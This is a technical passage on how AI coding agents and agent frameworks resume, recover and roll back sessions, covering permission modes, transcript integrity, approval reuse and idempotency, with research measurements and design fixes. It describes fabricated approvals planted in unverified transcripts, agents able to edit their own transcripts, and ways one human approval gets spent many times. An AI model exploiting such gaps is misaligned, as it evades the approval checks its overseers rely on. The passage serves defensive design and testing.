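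In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested how much of this carries over in practice. They used Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Gemini CLI has saved sessions automatically since late 2025, as Beeson and Wotherspoon (2025) announced in *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access. The researchers judged the outcome from the container's files and processes because an agent's own report can be wrong.

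The permission mode did not carry over in any of the three tests that covered it. Li and colleagues had expected it to, based on the documentation, and revised their analysis. For Claude Code, the result also appears to contradict Anthropic's statement that `claude --continue` restores the mode.

The researchers' result agrees with Anthropic's rules for non-interactive resumes. They ran all three products non-interactively, in their default, edit-accepting and bypass modes. Under Anthropic's rules, a non-interactive resume from any of those modes starts as a new run would. Plan mode is the only mode that a non-interactive resume can restore, and the researchers didn't test it. Their result therefore confirms the third row of the table above for the modes they tested, but doesn't apply when a developer resumes from an interactive terminal.

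The evidence on Codex is harder to reconcile. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, as of May 2026, states that every resumed run keeps the original transcript, plan history and approvals, and it includes non-interactive examples. "Approvals" may mean the record of past decisions, which the model can read as context, or individual grants, which Li and colleagues didn't test. Neither meaning covers the approval policy and sandbox that the harness enforces. Codex may also have changed between May and October. Until OpenAI specifies which settings a resumed run restores, a script should pass them every time.

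A scheduled task persisted in Claude Code, although it didn't run during the 200 seconds the researchers watched. If a harness restores a task but resets the permission mode, an action the user scheduled under one set of permissions may run under another. Li and colleagues recommend that a harness ask the user again about the schedules it restores. That is right for a task that deploys or deletes something. But if a task checks the tests every hour and alerts an engineer, pausing it until the user answers could do more harm than running it, so the harness could keep it running and show it in a list.

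### Whether the transcript can be trusted

In all 24 runs, the three products loaded saved conversations without checking whether anyone had altered them. A resumed model may therefore receive a message that is labeled as the user's but that the user never wrote.

A false approval in the transcript could mislead the auto-mode classifier as well as the model, though Li and colleagues didn't test that. The saved permission mode comes from the same record, which is reason enough to require a fresh decision before restoring bypass mode.

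The agent itself may alter the transcript, as the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could in bypass mode. Anthropic had already added an auto-mode rule against tampering with transcript files in version 2.1.205. The same release added a statement to background-task notifications that no human input has occurred, so that the model doesn't act on a fabricated approval in the transcript. Both changes help during a session, but the rule applies only in auto mode, and in the October tests a later version of Claude Code still didn't verify the file on resume.

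A checksum stored beside the transcript would catch a damaged file but not a deliberate change, because whoever can edit the transcript can also recompute the checksum. A digital signature is stronger if the agent cannot reach the signing key. A separate account or service should hold the key. An environment variable is a poor place for it because Li and colleagues found that, under all three harnesses, one process could read those of another process belonging to the same user.

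Li and colleagues also call for a log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, where software can add entries but not change old ones. If this log also held the user's messages and approvals, the harness could check the transcript against it when the session resumes. A team without either protection can still keep approvals out of the transcript and confirm any consent found there before taking an irreversible step.

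### Bugs in resume code

Cursor's staff explained in *Cursor cli* why a user's conversation had stayed in Ask mode. The command-line agent saves the mode in a database and loads it on `--resume`. The interactive interface resets the mode when the user switches sessions, but the non-interactive command doesn't. That command's `--mode` flag accepted only `plan` and `ask`, so no flag could return the agent to normal work.

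Another user in the thread had approved a plan and let the agent begin carrying it out, but after a resume the agent was back in planning mode. The database had apparently kept the mode from the start of the work and missed the later change. As a workaround, staff eventually suggested opening the conversation interactively, switching it to Agent mode and exiting, so that Cursor saves the new mode. This bug left the agent more restricted than the user intended, but a harness with the same fault could just as easily miss a switch into planning mode and leave the agent free to make changes.

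A bug in OpenAI's `codex-plugin-cc`, which hands tasks from Claude Code to Codex, made an agent too restricted. In the plugin's pull request 426, *fix*, GitHub user mvanhorn (2026) traced the bug to the approval policy. The plugin requested a sandbox with write access to the workspace, but always set the policy to `never`, which stops Codex from asking for approval. With that combination, Codex silently made the sandbox effectively read-only, so even a request to create `test.txt` failed.

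The plugin had separate branches for starting and resuming a conversation. Neither passed on an approval policy, and the function they both called defaulted to `never`, so mvanhorn had to correct both branches. If mvanhorn had corrected only the branch for new conversations, the agent would have been able to edit files at first but not after somebody resumed it. The proposed tests cover a new task that writes, a read-only task and a resumed task that writes.

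Codex's developers have made that kind of partial change. A January 2026 OpenAI commit fixes an inconsistency that arose because someone forgot to apply an earlier change to `codex exec resume --last`. Another commit makes flags that worked for new non-interactive runs, including the one that bypasses approvals and the sandbox, also work after `resume`.

Claude Code had a bug that failed open: after it restarted a stalled background session, the session could re-run a turn the user had cancelled with Esc. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.200 list the fix but don't give the cause. The saved state may have kept the user's request without the cancellation. The same release fixed background sessions that silently stopped mid-turn after the computer had been asleep. A harness that restarts work readily enough to avoid such stops needs a durable record of cancellations, and should save each cancellation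 there before telling the user that the work has stopped.

### One code path for new and resumed sessions

These bugs are easier to avoid if a harness creates and resumes sessions through the same function, with the saved state as an optional input. OpenAI was working towards a single path for resuming and forking as early as September 2025. In outline, using the three sets from the intersection rule, the function could look like this:

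```python
def open_session(request, saved=None):
    P = read_current_policy()
    E = start_sandbox_and_monitor(P)
    if saved is None:
        S = permissions_from_defaults(request)
    else:
        S = permissions_from_record(verify(saved))
    return start_agent(allowed=S & P & E)
```

The terminal command, the picker, the non-interactive command and the restart after a crash would all call `open_session`. A developer who adds a new kind of restriction would then enforce it in one place, and the only code specific to resuming would be the line that verifies and reads the saved record.

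A shared function can also spread a mistake to every route. The Codex plugin's shared function supplied `never` whenever a caller left out the policy, which hid the omission in both branches. If the function had required a policy, the first test run would have stopped with an error. For the same reason, `permissions_from_record` should report a missing restriction instead of filling it in from the defaults, so that the harness can refuse or ask.

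New and resumed sessions can share a path, but the function still has to take the saved state as an input, even when the caller is a script. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code comes close to treating a resumed session as new. That rule is simple and easy to predict, but it discards a user's choice of Manual mode.

### Resume checklist

1. Open the session by its ID, and make sure that no other process is using it.
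2. Verify the transcript against a signature or a log that the agent cannot change. If neither exists, confirm any earlier approval before relying on it.
3. Compare the permission mode with the one in force at the pause. In scripts, set it explicitly every time.
4. Pass the original launch flags again. A small launch script kept in version control is more reliable than shell history.
5. Check that deny rules are loaded, including any that came from `--settings`, `--disallowedTools` or a plugin.
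6. If the session used a custom agent, confirm that its definition loaded with the right tools, and stop if it didn't.
7. Put new instructions in the chat as well as in a system-prompt flag, and pass old system-prompt text again so that it survives compaction.
8. Wait for the sandbox, monitor and tool servers before letting the model take its first turn.
9. Review scheduled tasks and active goals, and subtract earlier spending from the budget.
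10. Look for cancelled work that has restarted, and handle pending approvals separately.
11. Attempt one harmless action that the restored constraints should block, such as creating an empty file in plan mode, and check that the harness refuses it.

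## Resuming after a pause for approval or a crash

The release agent's approval to deploy version 12 covers one deployment, so a resumed agent needs a record of whether any process has already acted on that approval.

Many teams handle such approvals with a workflow framework, a library for building agents from separate steps and saving progress between them. The framework can pause a run until a person answers a question, and it can resume a run after its process crashes. Both features use the same saved state, but they don't always treat finished work the same way.

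### How a framework parks a run

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, arranges an agent's work as a graph of functions, or nodes. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes a pause for approval:

1. A node calls `interrupt()` with a question, such as "Deploy version 12?"
2. The call raises an exception that stops the node. LangGraph saves the graph's state under a thread ID and passes the question to the application.
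3. Once a person has answered, perhaps days later, the application calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
4. LangGraph loads the state and restarts the node from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the node continues.

Any code above the `interrupt()` call therefore runs again. LangChain advises developers to put actions that affect outside systems after the call or in a separate node. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer objected that this meant splitting each node in two, because the nodes had to do some work exactly once before a human review.

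OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building custom agents, pauses when the model requests a tool that needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending approval request with a resumable state. The application records the decision in that state and resumes the agent from it. If the review takes a while, the application can convert the state to text, store it and load it later.

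Other frameworks store approvals elsewhere. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes pending requests and responses in its checkpoints. Agno's *With approval record* describes a separate database record, which the client resolves by its ID before the run continues. A record outside the checkpoint makes it easier to detect when a rollback restores an approval that was already used. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes a workflow engine that pauses the run, without using compute, until another system sends the decision as a message.

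### Exactly-once, at-least-once and idempotent

Suppose an agent has approval to pay a supplier's €500 invoice. It sends the request, and the connection drops before the bank replies. The agent can't tell whether the bank has paid.

- With *at-least-once* behaviour, the agent retries until the bank confirms. The supplier gets the money, possibly twice.
- With *at-most-once* behaviour, the agent never retries. The supplier never gets the money twice, but may not get it at all.
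- With *exactly-once* behaviour, the supplier gets €500 one time, whatever fails along the way.

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing further. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending €500 is not. The bank can make the payment idempotent by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label unique to that payment that the agent sends with every attempt. If the bank has already handled a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again, so the agent can retry as often as it needs to.

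### The Resume Contract

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six properties that a framework needs if developers are to put payments or deployments behind its pauses:

| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded state, not from its initial values |
| Effect exactly-once | A pause, crash or resume never repeats an effect that has already happened |
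| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately answers the same question again to start a second branch, that branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save state that has the wrong form |
| Consume-once | At most one resume uses an approval, and stray repeats of the answer do nothing |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

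A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties, so Khan also requires runs to finish eventually. To check that the properties are compatible, Khan wrote a reference design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, and proved that the design satisfies all six for any number of steps.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. A second "yes" to the same question may be an accidental repeat, which the framework should ignore, or a request for a new branch, which it should carry out. If the two messages are identical, the framework can't distinguish them, so any fixed response is wrong in one of the cases. Choosing at random would still be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Khan concludes that the programming interface must let callers mark a deliberate fork. For an irreversible action, it is safer to treat an unmarked answer as a repeat.

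### How one approval can be used twice

Consume-once has two clauses. The *consumption count* clause allows at most one resume to use each approval. The *effect inertness* clause requires that an unmarked answer have no effects if the approval has already been used or the run has finished.

A system can break the count clause even though only one effect follows. Suppose the approver clicks "Approve" and the browser sends the answer twice, to processes A and B:

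1. A reads the record and finds the approval waiting.
2. B reads the record and also finds it waiting.
3. A takes the approval and asks the deployment service to deploy version 12, using the approval's ID as the idempotency key.
4. B takes the approval and sends the same request.
5. The service recognises the key and returns A's result to B.

Version 12 goes out once, but two processes have each used a permission that the approver gave once, and the audit log shows two uses of one decision. A test that only counts deployments would miss the second use. Both processes carry on with the release, so a later step that has no idempotency key, such as emailing customers, may happen twice. Khan's model includes a case like this in which the count clause fails and every other property holds.

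### Measurements on five frameworks

Khan tested the frameworks in July 2026, mostly without a language model. Small Python functions with fixed values stood in for the agent's steps, and each step that represented an irreversible action increased a counter or added a line to a ledger outside the framework. Khan paused or crashed each run, resumed it and counted the effects. Some crashes were exceptions raised in the code, but Khan also reproduced the crash results by killing the process.

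| Framework and version | Documented behaviour | What happened to completed work |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful nodes don't run again | Not repeated after an approval, but repeated after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Earlier work in the step may run again, so developers should make it safe to repeat | Repeated |
| CrewAI 1.15.2, restoring a checkpoint | Completed work doesn't run again | Repeated |
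| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Runs can resume from a saved file | Not repeated, but a run that crashed inside a step could not resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The application saves and reloads the state itself | Restoring the same state twice caused no further effects |

In the crash test, LangGraph had already saved the finished task's result when the process died, but it ran the task again on resume. Khan then killed a two-task run after each of its five save operations, and LangGraph repeated completed work in all four cases where the run was unfinished. Developers use the same interface to resume after an approval or a crash, so one who has tested only approvals could easily assume that crashes are safe too.

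Pausing for a person's answer was more reliable. Khan tested the three frameworks that support such pauses by killing processes while they waited. Each time, the question survived, and the action that depended on it ran once after the person answered.

LlamaIndex's behaviour matches its documentation, and developers can avoid the repetition by putting the question in one step and handling the answer in the next. When Khan did this, LlamaIndex did not repeat the first step.

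In Khan's test, CrewAI re-ran a completed step after a crash, although CrewAI's *Checkpointing* promises that users can "resume without re-running completed work". The first step added 1 to a counter and the second added 10. CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first step, and the second step then crashed. After the restore, the first step ran again, but the counter still ended at the correct total of 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt it from its initial value. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the saved state looked correct. With CrewAI's separate `@persist` feature, which makes no such promise, the counter reached 12.

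Khan ran this test on flows, which are sequences of ordinary functions, and has not yet tested crews, which are teams of model-driven agents. CrewAI also states that a restored run skips completed tasks, and its tutorial shows this for a crew. CrewAI labels the feature an early release, so developers should repeat the test on the version they use.

When a run crashed inside a step, pydantic-graph avoided duplicates only because its resume function rejected the saved file. A long model call makes such a crash likely. Runs that Khan killed between steps resumed correctly. Version 2 removed the feature that saved and resumed runs.

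LangGraph also kept using an old answer after Khan changed it. When Khan answered a question with `True` and then sent `False` to the same checkpoint, LangGraph saved the new answer but again returned the result for `True`. In all 80 runs with Claude models, the agent called the gated tool again with the original value after Khan had edited the decision. A person who changes a "yes" to a "no" could therefore trigger the approved action again. Khan found the fault in all five LangGraph releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

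### Two answers at the same time

LangChain's documentation recommends placing an action after the `interrupt()` call, with the comment that this "ensures it only runs once after approval is received". In Khan's tests, LangGraph ignored an answer repeated after the run had finished, so the action ran only once. But when two processes sharing a database answered the same pause at the same time, the action ran twice in all 10 runs, without an error in either process.

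Khan repeated the test with 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16 processes, with arrival times up to 25 milliseconds apart, on SQLite and PostgreSQL databases. Each of the 40 combinations was run ten times. The 400 approvals should have led to 400 actions, but LangGraph carried out 2,628. Khan calls the share of processes that acted on the approval the *saturation*. It was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never fell below 0.933. With 16 processes starting together, one approval produced 16 actions every time.

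This happens because LangGraph reads the approval, runs the gated node and only then permanently records that the approval has been used. Any process that reads the record before then still finds the approval available. Khan confirmed this by slowing the gated node to two seconds. All four competing processes then got through, even when their arrivals were spread over one second. If an agent waited half a minute for a model's reply inside that node, its approval would remain available for about as long.

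The processes don't have to share a machine. In a test with two computers and a gated node that took five seconds, each computer ran the action once in all 10 runs. In an earlier attempt with a two-second node, the remote computer's answer arrived after the node had finished, and LangGraph ignored it.

Khan staged these collisions, so the figures don't measure how often they occur in production. But ordinary events can cause them, such as a web client resending a slow request or two workers picking up the same message from a queue. LangGraph's saved state records only one of the branches, so a team has to check the outside service to find the duplicates.

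### What the OpenAI Agents SDK saves about approvals

OpenAI's *RunState*, the reference page for the TypeScript SDK's saved state, lists an `approvals` record in the serialised text. Each entry has an `approved` and a `rejected` field, each holding either a list of strings or a true/false value. By default, an approval covers one tool call. If the application sets `alwaysApprove`, the approval covers every later call to that tool in the run. Presumably, the lists identify individual calls and `true` marks a standing approval.

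The record has no field for whether the agent has used an approval. The SDK saves tool results elsewhere in the state, so a copy made after the tool ran shows that it did. But a copy made between the decision and the tool call contains the approval and no result from that call, so if two workers load it, each has what looks like a valid, unused permission.

Such copies are easy to make. OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, a guide to the Python version, includes an example that writes the paused state to a file, which a different process could load later. OpenAI treats a stored state as the same run, but the file alone doesn't prevent someone from continuing that run twice.

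Khan tested the Agents SDK with real models, and restoring a saved session never repeated a completed tool call in 80 runs. But those sessions contained a finished call, so the result doesn't cover a paused state with an unused approval.

The saved state also identifies the current agent only by name, and in OpenAI's example the application supplies the agent's definition when it loads the file. A tool's code can therefore change between the approval and the call. The application could detect this by storing a hash of the tool's code with the approval, like the build hash for version 12. The SDK also saves standing approvals, so the application should ask for them again after a long pause.

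### Claiming an approval before acting on it

To stop two processes from using the same approval, the harness can require each process to claim it in a shared database first. The claim has to be atomic, meaning that the database checks whether the approval is free and marks it as taken in one indivisible operation. If these were separate steps, a second process could check between them and also find the approval free.

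In outline, the harness could handle an answer like this:

```python
def act_on_answer(approval_id, answer, worker):
    approval = load_approval(approval_id)
    check_conditions(approval)    # same build, not expired
    if not insert_claim(approval_id, answer, worker):
        raise AlreadyClaimed(approval_id)
    if answer == "approve":
        start_if_still_owner(approval_id, worker)
        result = deploy(approval.build, key=approval_id)
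        record_result(approval_id, result)
```

The function `insert_claim` adds one row to a table in which each approval ID can appear only once. If 16 processes try to add the same ID, the database accepts one row and rejects 15, and those 15 processes stop before they reach any gated code. The table should be separate from the agent's checkpoints, so that restoring an old checkpoint doesn't erase a claim.

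A rejection also needs to claim the approval, or a late "yes" could claim it after someone had said no. The first answer to arrive then wins. If a rejection should win even when it arrives second, the harness has to store it and check for it immediately before deploying.

Khan built a repair of this kind for LangGraph in a package called Remit. The first version claimed the approval when LangGraph saved the answer. It failed in every run because LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the gated node is already running, so the process that lost the claim received its error after the action had happened. Khan then moved the claim to the point where LangGraph loads the saved state, before it runs any node. The action then ran exactly once in all 10 runs on each database and in all 10 runs across two computers.

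A side effect of the new position is that inspecting a paused run can use up its approval, because LangGraph loads the state through the same call for inspecting a run as for continuing it. This happened in Khan's tests. Remit therefore leaves the protection off by default, and developers who switch it on must mark each inspection with a flag. A team that writes its own harness can avoid the problem by keeping a separate function for answers, as in the outline above.

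### If the process dies after the claim

A claim prevents double use, but it can also leave an approval stuck. If the process that made the claim crashes, no other process can act on the approval until someone resolves the claim. What the harness should do depends on how far the dead process got:

| Moment of the crash | What the claim table shows | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| After the claim, before the start mark | Claimed | No deployment |
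| After the start mark, before the service receives the request | Started, no result | No deployment |
| After the deployment, before the harness records the result | Started, no result | Version 12 is live |

If the table shows only a claim, another process can take over after rechecking the approval's conditions. The old process may just be slow, for example because its laptop was asleep, so the takeover must change the claim's owner atomically. `start_if_still_owner` then fails for the old process, which stops before deploying.

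The two "started" cases look identical in the table. Khan's tests show that a framework can repeat an action if it handles both cases by running the step again. Killing the process just before the action left no entry in the ledger. Killing it just after the action left one entry, and the action happened a second time when the run resumed.

The harness therefore should not release the claim and start over. If the deployment service accepts idempotency keys, the harness can repeat the request with the same key, as long as the service still has the key on record from before the crash. Otherwise, it can check whether version 12 is live on the service. If neither is possible, it should ask the developer and say that the deployment may already have happened. Before repeating any request, the harness must confirm that the approval's conditions still hold, because the repeat may be the first request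 the service receives.

Khan did not measure the effects of a crash between the claim and the action, so this procedure is based on reasoning, and a team should test it on its own system.

Durable-execution engines, which record each step's result and reuse it during recovery, reduce the work but don't close this gap. One such engine, DBOS 2.27.0, passed all of Khan's tests, including one that killed the process while it waited for approval. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer. Khan's duplicate-answer test of DBOS used a run that had already finished, so it doesn't show how DBOS handles simultaneous answers. Khan also notes that Temporal may run an outside action more than once and relies on the developer to supply an idempotency key.

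## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

After a crash, the harness restores the agent's latest saved state. In a rollback, a person or the agent picks an older checkpoint, usually because the work has gone wrong. The agent then forgets what it did after that point, but the emails it sent and the versions it deployed remain.

Rollback can help an agent finish its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let an agent rewind its conversation and files when it judged that it was stuck. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this option succeeded more often than agents that continued from the current state, restarted from the beginning or had a safety model review each action. Researchers have given less attention to how rollback affects permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It warns that a system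 which reverts its own records without tracking outside effects can restore a revoked permission.

### The agent goes back and the world does not

Suppose the release agent has finished planning, and the developer has approved the deployment of the rebuilt version 12.

| Time | Event | Agent's state | Deployment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness saves a checkpoint | Approval unused | Version 11 live |
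| 10:05 | The agent deploys version 12 | Approval used | Version 12 live |
| 10:20 | The agent garbles the release notes | Approval used | Version 12 live |
| 10:30 | The developer rolls the agent back to 10:00 | Approval unused | Version 12 live |

The restore worked correctly, since the agent's state at 10:30 is exactly what it was at 10:00. But the agent now holds an unused approval for a deployment that has already happened. If it continues, it may deploy again.

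Computer scientists ran into this problem when they tried to record the state of several computers at once. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The photographers need several pictures and cannot take them all at once, but the combined picture still has to make sense. In one of the paper's examples, two processes pass a single token back and forth. An observer records the first process while it holds the token, then records the connection just after the process has sent it. The combined record shows two tokens, one in the process and one in the connection, although the system only ever has one.

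A *consistent cut* is a set of recorded states, one from each part of a system, in which the cause of every recorded event is also recorded. If one part's state shows that a message was received, the sender's state must show that it was sent. The 10:30 row fails this test because the deployment service has received a request that the agent has no record of sending. The approval is like the token because the agent still holds it, although the service has already acted on it.

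When every part belongs to the same system, recovery software can repair an inconsistent cut by rolling back the receiver too. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that this may force other parts to roll back in turn, sometimes to the start. Recovery software can't roll back the outside world. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out.

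This creates the *output commit problem*. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state it was in when it sent it, whatever fails later. The release agent must therefore save a record of the deployment request before sending it. After a crash, recovery starts from the latest record, so the agent can learn of the request. A deliberate rollback goes back past that record, so the harness needs a second copy where the rollback doesn't reach.

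Some older recovery systems also logged each unpredictable event, such as an incoming message, and replayed them in order, so the restarted process reached the same state as before. Agent frameworks generally just run the later steps again. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, LangGraph repeats everything after the chosen checkpoint, including model calls, requests to other services and questions to people, and any of these may produce a different result.

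### What a checkpoint restores

The *recovery boundary* is the line between the state that a checkpoint restores and the state that it leaves alone. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, sort agent checkpoints into three groups by this boundary. Their examples include Hermes, a general-purpose agent; Cline, a coding agent that runs inside an editor; E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes; and Google's ADK, a library for building agents. Each boundary covers different control state:

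| Boundary | Examples | Control state that goes back | Control state that stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI, ADK | Chat rules, and approvals saved with the workflow | Settings files, the sandbox, records on other services |
| Workspace files | Hermes, Cline, Claude Code | Settings files in the workspace, if the checkpoint includes them | The organisation's settings, records on other services and sometimes the conversation |
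| Whole machine | E2B | All files, and values in the memory of running programs, such as a permission mode | Records on servers, and the harness if it runs elsewhere |

When an agent returns to an earlier framework checkpoint, it loses any rule that the developer typed into the chat after that checkpoint. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes how this happens in ADK. The undone requests, including any rule such as "don't touch the billing module", stay in a log for auditing, but the software leaves them out of the model's input.

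Rewinding a session in ADK also leaves user-level and application-level data unchanged, so a developer could record used approvals there to keep them marked as used. ADK doesn't update the session's state, files and log in a single step, so Google advises against rewinding a session that is still active.

Workspace checkpoints differ in which files they include. Cline copies the complete workspace, so if the developer adds a deny rule to a settings file in the workspace at 10:10, a rollback to 10:00 removes it. Claude Code tracks only the edits that its own file tools make, so a rule added by hand would normally survive. But Anthropic notes that a rewind also leaves in place any changes made by shell commands and most changes made by subagents, which can produce a mixture of old and new files that never existed together. By default, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB.

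Cline and Claude Code let the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation is useful when it has become confused but the code is good. However, restoring just one of the two is also the easiest way to create an inconsistent cut, in which the files and the conversation come from different points in time. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* explains that the function for rewinding files in the company's toolkit for custom agents always leaves the conversation unchanged. The conversation can therefore still contain the message "all tests pass" after the files that passed have been replaced by earlier versions.

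A whole-machine snapshot avoids this because it captures files and memory at the same moment. But E2B allows one snapshot to start many sandboxes. If the snapshot contains an unused approval, every new sandbox gets a copy, and only a record kept outside all of them can limit the approval to one use.

### Execution continuity and five ways to lose it

An agent carries conclusions across a rollback, such as that a file passed a scan, that the developer approved a payment, or that nobody has sent an email yet. Wu and colleagues use the term *execution continuity* for the requirement that these conclusions, taken together, still match a history that could have produced them. A rollback can violate this requirement by restoring a combination of states that could never have arisen. It can also restore a possible state but let the agent take a step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as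 paying twice on one approval.

They identify five failures, each of which can happen by accident:

- *Incomplete internal state.* The checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state. An agent removes malicious code from a repository, scans the files and notes that they are clean. A rollback restores only the files, so the malicious code returns, and the agent releases it on the strength of the earlier scan.
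- *Inconsistent checkpoint.* The checkpoint has all the parts, but from different moments. An agent patches a vulnerable file and the tests pass. The harness restores the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the patch, and the agent submits the vulnerable version.
- *External state mismatch.* The restored state depends on an outside fact that has changed. An agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, a rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends that person the next document.
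- *Unbound nondeterministic replay.* A repeated step has a different outcome, and nothing ties the agent to the first one. An agent tests a release on a random sample of the test suite and finds a defect, but crashes before saving the result. After the rollback it draws another sample, misses the defect and publishes the release.
- *Unrecorded external effect.* The agent forgets something it has done. It creates a new cloud credential and crashes before noting the identifier. After the rollback it creates another, leaving the first one active with nobody keeping track of it.

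Someone who can trigger a crash or choose which checkpoint is restored could cause these failures on purpose. The safeguards against accidental failures also make deliberate attempts harder.

### How often the failures occurred

To measure the failures, Wu and colleagues took 347 task traces from two benchmarks, TerminalBench and AgentBench, which cover work such as programming, system configuration and database queries. They ran the tasks on five systems, for 1,735 executions in total. After each run they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism, repeated later steps where necessary and recorded which failures appeared. Each system's column below is out of 347:

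| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All 1,735 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 |
| External state mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| Unrecorded external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

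The first two rows reflect each system's recovery boundary. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out the workspace, so they often miss state that the agent needs, but everything they do save comes from a single moment. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore them to a different moment than the conversation. Hermes, for example, undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the restored files are. E2B had neither problem.

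The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often a rollback breaks a safety rule. The researchers counted state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome, which includes much ordinary work. They also restored checkpoints at random, whereas a developer would choose one for a reason. The 2.3% figure for unrecorded effects is probably too low. Few of the benchmark tasks sent anything to an outside service, so an agent that makes payments or deployments all day would have many more chances to fail this way.

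Phrases whose meaning depends on when or where the agent reads them are one source of external mismatches, and they are easy to fix. The researchers found 1,357 such phrases in the agents' saved state, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. A note that "the current build has approval" refers to a different build once the build changes. Giving the build's hash instead keeps the note tied to the build that was approved.

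Unrecorded effects are harder to prevent. A harness can save its progress either before or after it acts. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and forced a failure between the two operations. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and saving first in 93, because the agent either repeated an action or skipped one it had never taken. Changing the order therefore doesn't solve the problem, though the figures don't measure how often it would occur in practice, since the failure was always forced at the worst moment.

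### Repeated payments and spent approvals

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment after a crash only if the second request carries the same key as the first. After a rollback, the agent may no longer have that key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated reference numbers. The agent made a transfer, and the researchers then restored a checkpoint from just before it. In all 10 trials, the restored agent's request went through as a new transfer, so the bank paid twice. The bank never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore. This was a small test on one model, but a more capable model would have the same difficulty, because it can't reproduce a random reference number that is no longer in its input.

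Agents are much better at avoiding duplicate actions when they can still see their first attempt. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied requests that timed out, without any rollback. When services accepted keys and the first request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but both retries with a newly invented key did. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies. A rolled-back agent needs this even more, but it works only if the harness stores the key outside the checkpoint.

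Zheng and colleagues also tested approvals in the form of one-use tokens. They returned the agent to the moment after it had received a token and had it use the token again. A server that checked only the token's signature accepted it in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used tokens refused every reuse. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows from the design, since a signature proves only that an approval is genuine, not that it is unused.

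The list of used tokens must not roll back either. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys. In the reported bug, a one-use token that someone had used to create a snapshot reappeared when the database was restored from that snapshot, and nobody could revoke it.

The researchers propose a layer between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the two calls mean the same thing, the layer returns the saved result without acting again. If they differ, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch, and it warns the agent about credentials that it has already used. The researchers tested the faults but did not build or evaluate this defence, and they acknowledge the comparing model could make mistakes. If the call deploys software, ordinary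 code could do the comparison by checking the build's hash and the target environment.

### A procedure for rolling back

Preparation has to start before anyone needs a rollback. The harness should keep a ledger of outside effects and approvals on a server that no checkpoint or machine snapshot includes. The agent should have no way to change old entries. The claim table that prevents two processes from using one approval can serve as this ledger. For the release agent, an entry might look like this:

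```text
approval:  A-12
build:     sha256 hash of the build the developer approved
target:    production
key:       A-12
status:    used
result:    version 12 live at 10:05
```

At 10:30, when the developer asks to go back to the 10:00 checkpoint, the harness takes these steps:

1. *Stop the agent and settle unfinished requests.* Rolling back the agent doesn't cancel a deployment that the service has already accepted.
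2. *Restore the conversation and files to the same moment.* If the developer wants only one of them, the harness should warn that earlier test results may no longer apply.
3. *Bring forward newer restrictions.* A deny rule or chat instruction that the developer added after 10:00 still applies, and the harness should also load any policy that has changed since then.
4. *Look up every restored approval in the ledger.* The checkpoint shows A-12 as unused, but the ledger shows it as used, and the ledger takes precedence.
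5. *Compare hashes.* Each saved test or scan result should include a hash of the files it covered. If the restored files have a different hash, the agent has to run the check again.
6. *Check outside facts again.* Version 12 is now live, so a plan that begins "replace version 11" is out of date.
7. *Ask the developer to choose between replay and fork.* The agent makes no outside calls until the developer has answered.

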